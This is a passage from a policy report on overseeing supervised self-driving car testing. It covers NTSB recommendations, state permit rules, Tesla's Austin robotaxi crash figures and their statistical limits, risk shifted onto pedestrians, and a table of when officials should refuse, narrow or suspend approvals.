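| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads | No closing date |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments, including how companies monitor operators | No closing date |
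| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | Unclear |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Unclear |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Encourage all states to do the same | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The closing date of a recommendation doesn't prove that the recipient did what the NTSB asked. For example, the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division. Companies can still choose whether to send NHTSA a self-assessment, and NHTSA doesn't evaluate the ones it gets.

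The NTSB has also asked carmakers to monitor drivers of Level 2 cars effectively and to stop the systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for. It wants NHTSA to set a performance standard for driver monitoring and make it compulsory. NHTSA (2020) replied that it would continue its research and then consider action. According to the NTSB's list, there is still no performance standard for driver monitoring or partial automation.

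American states have filled the gap in different ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. Under Arizona's 2018 rules, a company testing an empty car had to file a statement that, among other things, the car could bring itself to a safe stop. A company with a person in the car did not have to file anything, so the operator's presence alone counted as a safety measure.

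Pennsylvania began reviewing applications in 2018. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either two operators or one with enhanced training. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials asked each for more information before granting a permit. This suggests that their initial safety plans had gaps, but it doesn't show that the review prevented crashes. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether such state rules work.

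SAE International first published J3018, its guidance for test drivers, in 2015, before the Tempe crash. It gave advice on training and overseeing operators and on moving gradually to harder routes. SAE revised it in 2020 in light of the crash. But Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reported that no company operating at the time publicly claimed to follow it. Argo AI had passed an independent assessment but had since closed.

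An official can make following this voluntary guidance a condition of approval and ask for an independent assessor's report. Even if the report shows that the company trains and supervises its drivers properly, the company would still have to measure how many failures those drivers miss.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, shows how little can be learned about supervision from crash reports. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars accompanied by human monitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). TechSpot places the monitor in the front passenger seat, and Electrek describes the monitor's finger on a kill switch. A monitor with only a kill switch can stop the car but can't steer it around a hazard. In other cases the monitor sat behind the wheel, so an official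 needs to know whether there is a monitor and what controls the monitor has.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. Two caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) calculates a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven. By Tesla's figures, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

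The comparison is worrying but rough. Grzelewski (2026) makes clear in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* that the rate comes from Electrek, not from Tesla or NHTSA. It counts only paid miles, but some of the crashes happened with no passengers on board, so the cars must have driven further than that. Even if the mileage is right, there were only 14 crashes, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

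Some of the crashes were also not failures of the automation. A remote operator was driving in two of them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Tesla had reported 17 incidents by mid-May 2026, including one in which a pickup truck hit a robotaxi from behind at a stop sign, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*.

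An official should include crashes that were another driver's fault in the total and look for a pattern. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that gets hit from behind twice as often as ordinary cars, with the other driver blamed each time. If the robotaxis keep braking for no visible reason, the fleet is still making the road more dangerous. A single collision at a stop sign does not suggest this kind of danger.

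The most serious limitation is that the reports don't count the crashes that monitors prevented. Suppose all 14 crashes were failures that a monitor missed. If monitors miss one failure in ten, the cars failed 140 times, or once every 5,700 miles. If monitors miss one in 100, the cars failed 1,400 times, or once every 570 miles. The crash reports are consistent with either rate, and the difference matters a great deal when the company wants to remove the monitors.

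With a person monitoring them, the early prototype and the improved car have the same rate of uncaught failures. Without a monitor, every failure is uncaught, so the rate doubles for the improved car, to one every 50,000 miles, but rises a hundredfold for the prototype, to one every 1,000. A company that wants to run its cars without a monitor should therefore have to hand over its intervention records, and the official should judge the car by how often it fails, including the failures a monitor caught.

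Tesla has been making this change. In March 2026, Electrek counted one unsupervised robotaxi in Austin alongside about 35 supervised ones. By November, its driverless Cybercabs had been in eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the number of miles driven, nobody can tell whether they crashed more or less often than the supervised cars.

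*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, claims that crashes have risen faster than miles driven for both the robotaxis and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It also reports that the share of Full Self-Driving miles driven on city streets and other non-highway roads grew from 36% to 42% in about a year. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software was improving on every type of road. An official should therefore compare crash rates on the same type of road.

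### When the total falls but some people are worse off

Supervised automated cars can reduce total deaths while putting some people in more danger. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a region's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. After these cars arrive, 50 die in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half.

Koopman and Widen argue that a reduction in total harm doesn't settle whether the result is acceptable. In their most extreme example, deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They cite a European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before. They raise the same concern about testing, which can move risk from future road users to present ones, or onto poorer neighbourhoods whose residents are likely to receive less compensation.

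Banning the cars in this example would lead to 20 more deaths a year, which is the obvious objection to a ban. Koopman and Widen answer partly by predicting that the public won't accept a transfer of risk, but public anger doesn't prove that a policy is wrong. A better answer is that pedestrians face extra danger so that other people can travel more safely, and the company can often reduce that danger. The official could require better pedestrian detection or keep the cars off streets where many people walk. If neither worked, saving more lives would conflict with protecting pedestrians, and comparing the total number of deaths wouldn't be enough to resolve that conflict.

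Totals can also hide harm done by the automation. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over a certain distance. A new model with automatic emergency braking has 60 when people drive it themselves and 70 when they use its automated steering. The company can truthfully advertise 30% fewer crashes than average, even though the automated steering added ten. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the emergency braking makes up for the harm done by the automation. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one automated feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. A fair comparison would use the same model on similar roads, with the feature on and off.

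About one death occurs per 74 million miles driven on American roads, according to Koopman and Widen, so small test fleets won't produce enough deaths to compare groups. An official can instead ask how often supervisors had to intervene near pedestrians, cyclists or road workers, and how close the car came to them.

### When to refuse, suspend or narrow an approval

Different evidence calls for different decisions:

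| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| A known failure leaves too little time to brake, and only the driver could prevent the crash | Refuse |
| The company has switched off emergency braking without an equal replacement | Refuse |
| The company has no credible estimate of how many failures drivers miss | Refuse until it has one |
| Failures cluster in certain conditions, such as low sun | Bar use in those conditions |
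| Pedestrians or another group face more risk than before | Keep the cars away from places where that group is common until the company fixes the cause |
| Drivers miss clearly more failures than the approval assumed | Suspend |
| The company withholds intervention records or leaves gaze reports unread | Suspend |
| An update changes how the car fails or how it warns the driver | Hold back the update until the company has tested it with drivers |

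It helps to set the limits before testing begins. If an approval assumes that drivers miss 1% of failures, they should miss about two of the first 200. If that rate is correct, six or more misses would happen less than 2% of the time, so six would be a reasonable point to suspend the programme. After a death, the official shouldn't wait for the sixth miss, because every car with the same software may have the same fault.

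Suspension shouldn't be the response to every problem. If reporting any fault shuts down a company's whole programme, the company has a reason to stop looking for faults. If a company finds that its cars fail in low sun, reports the problem and switches the feature off at those times, it should normally be able to continue in other conditions.

Officials who suspend a company's tests also need to address the practice that caused the problem, since other companies may be following it too. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. When the NTSB published its report at the end of 2019, other companies could still legally test in the state exactly as Uber had.
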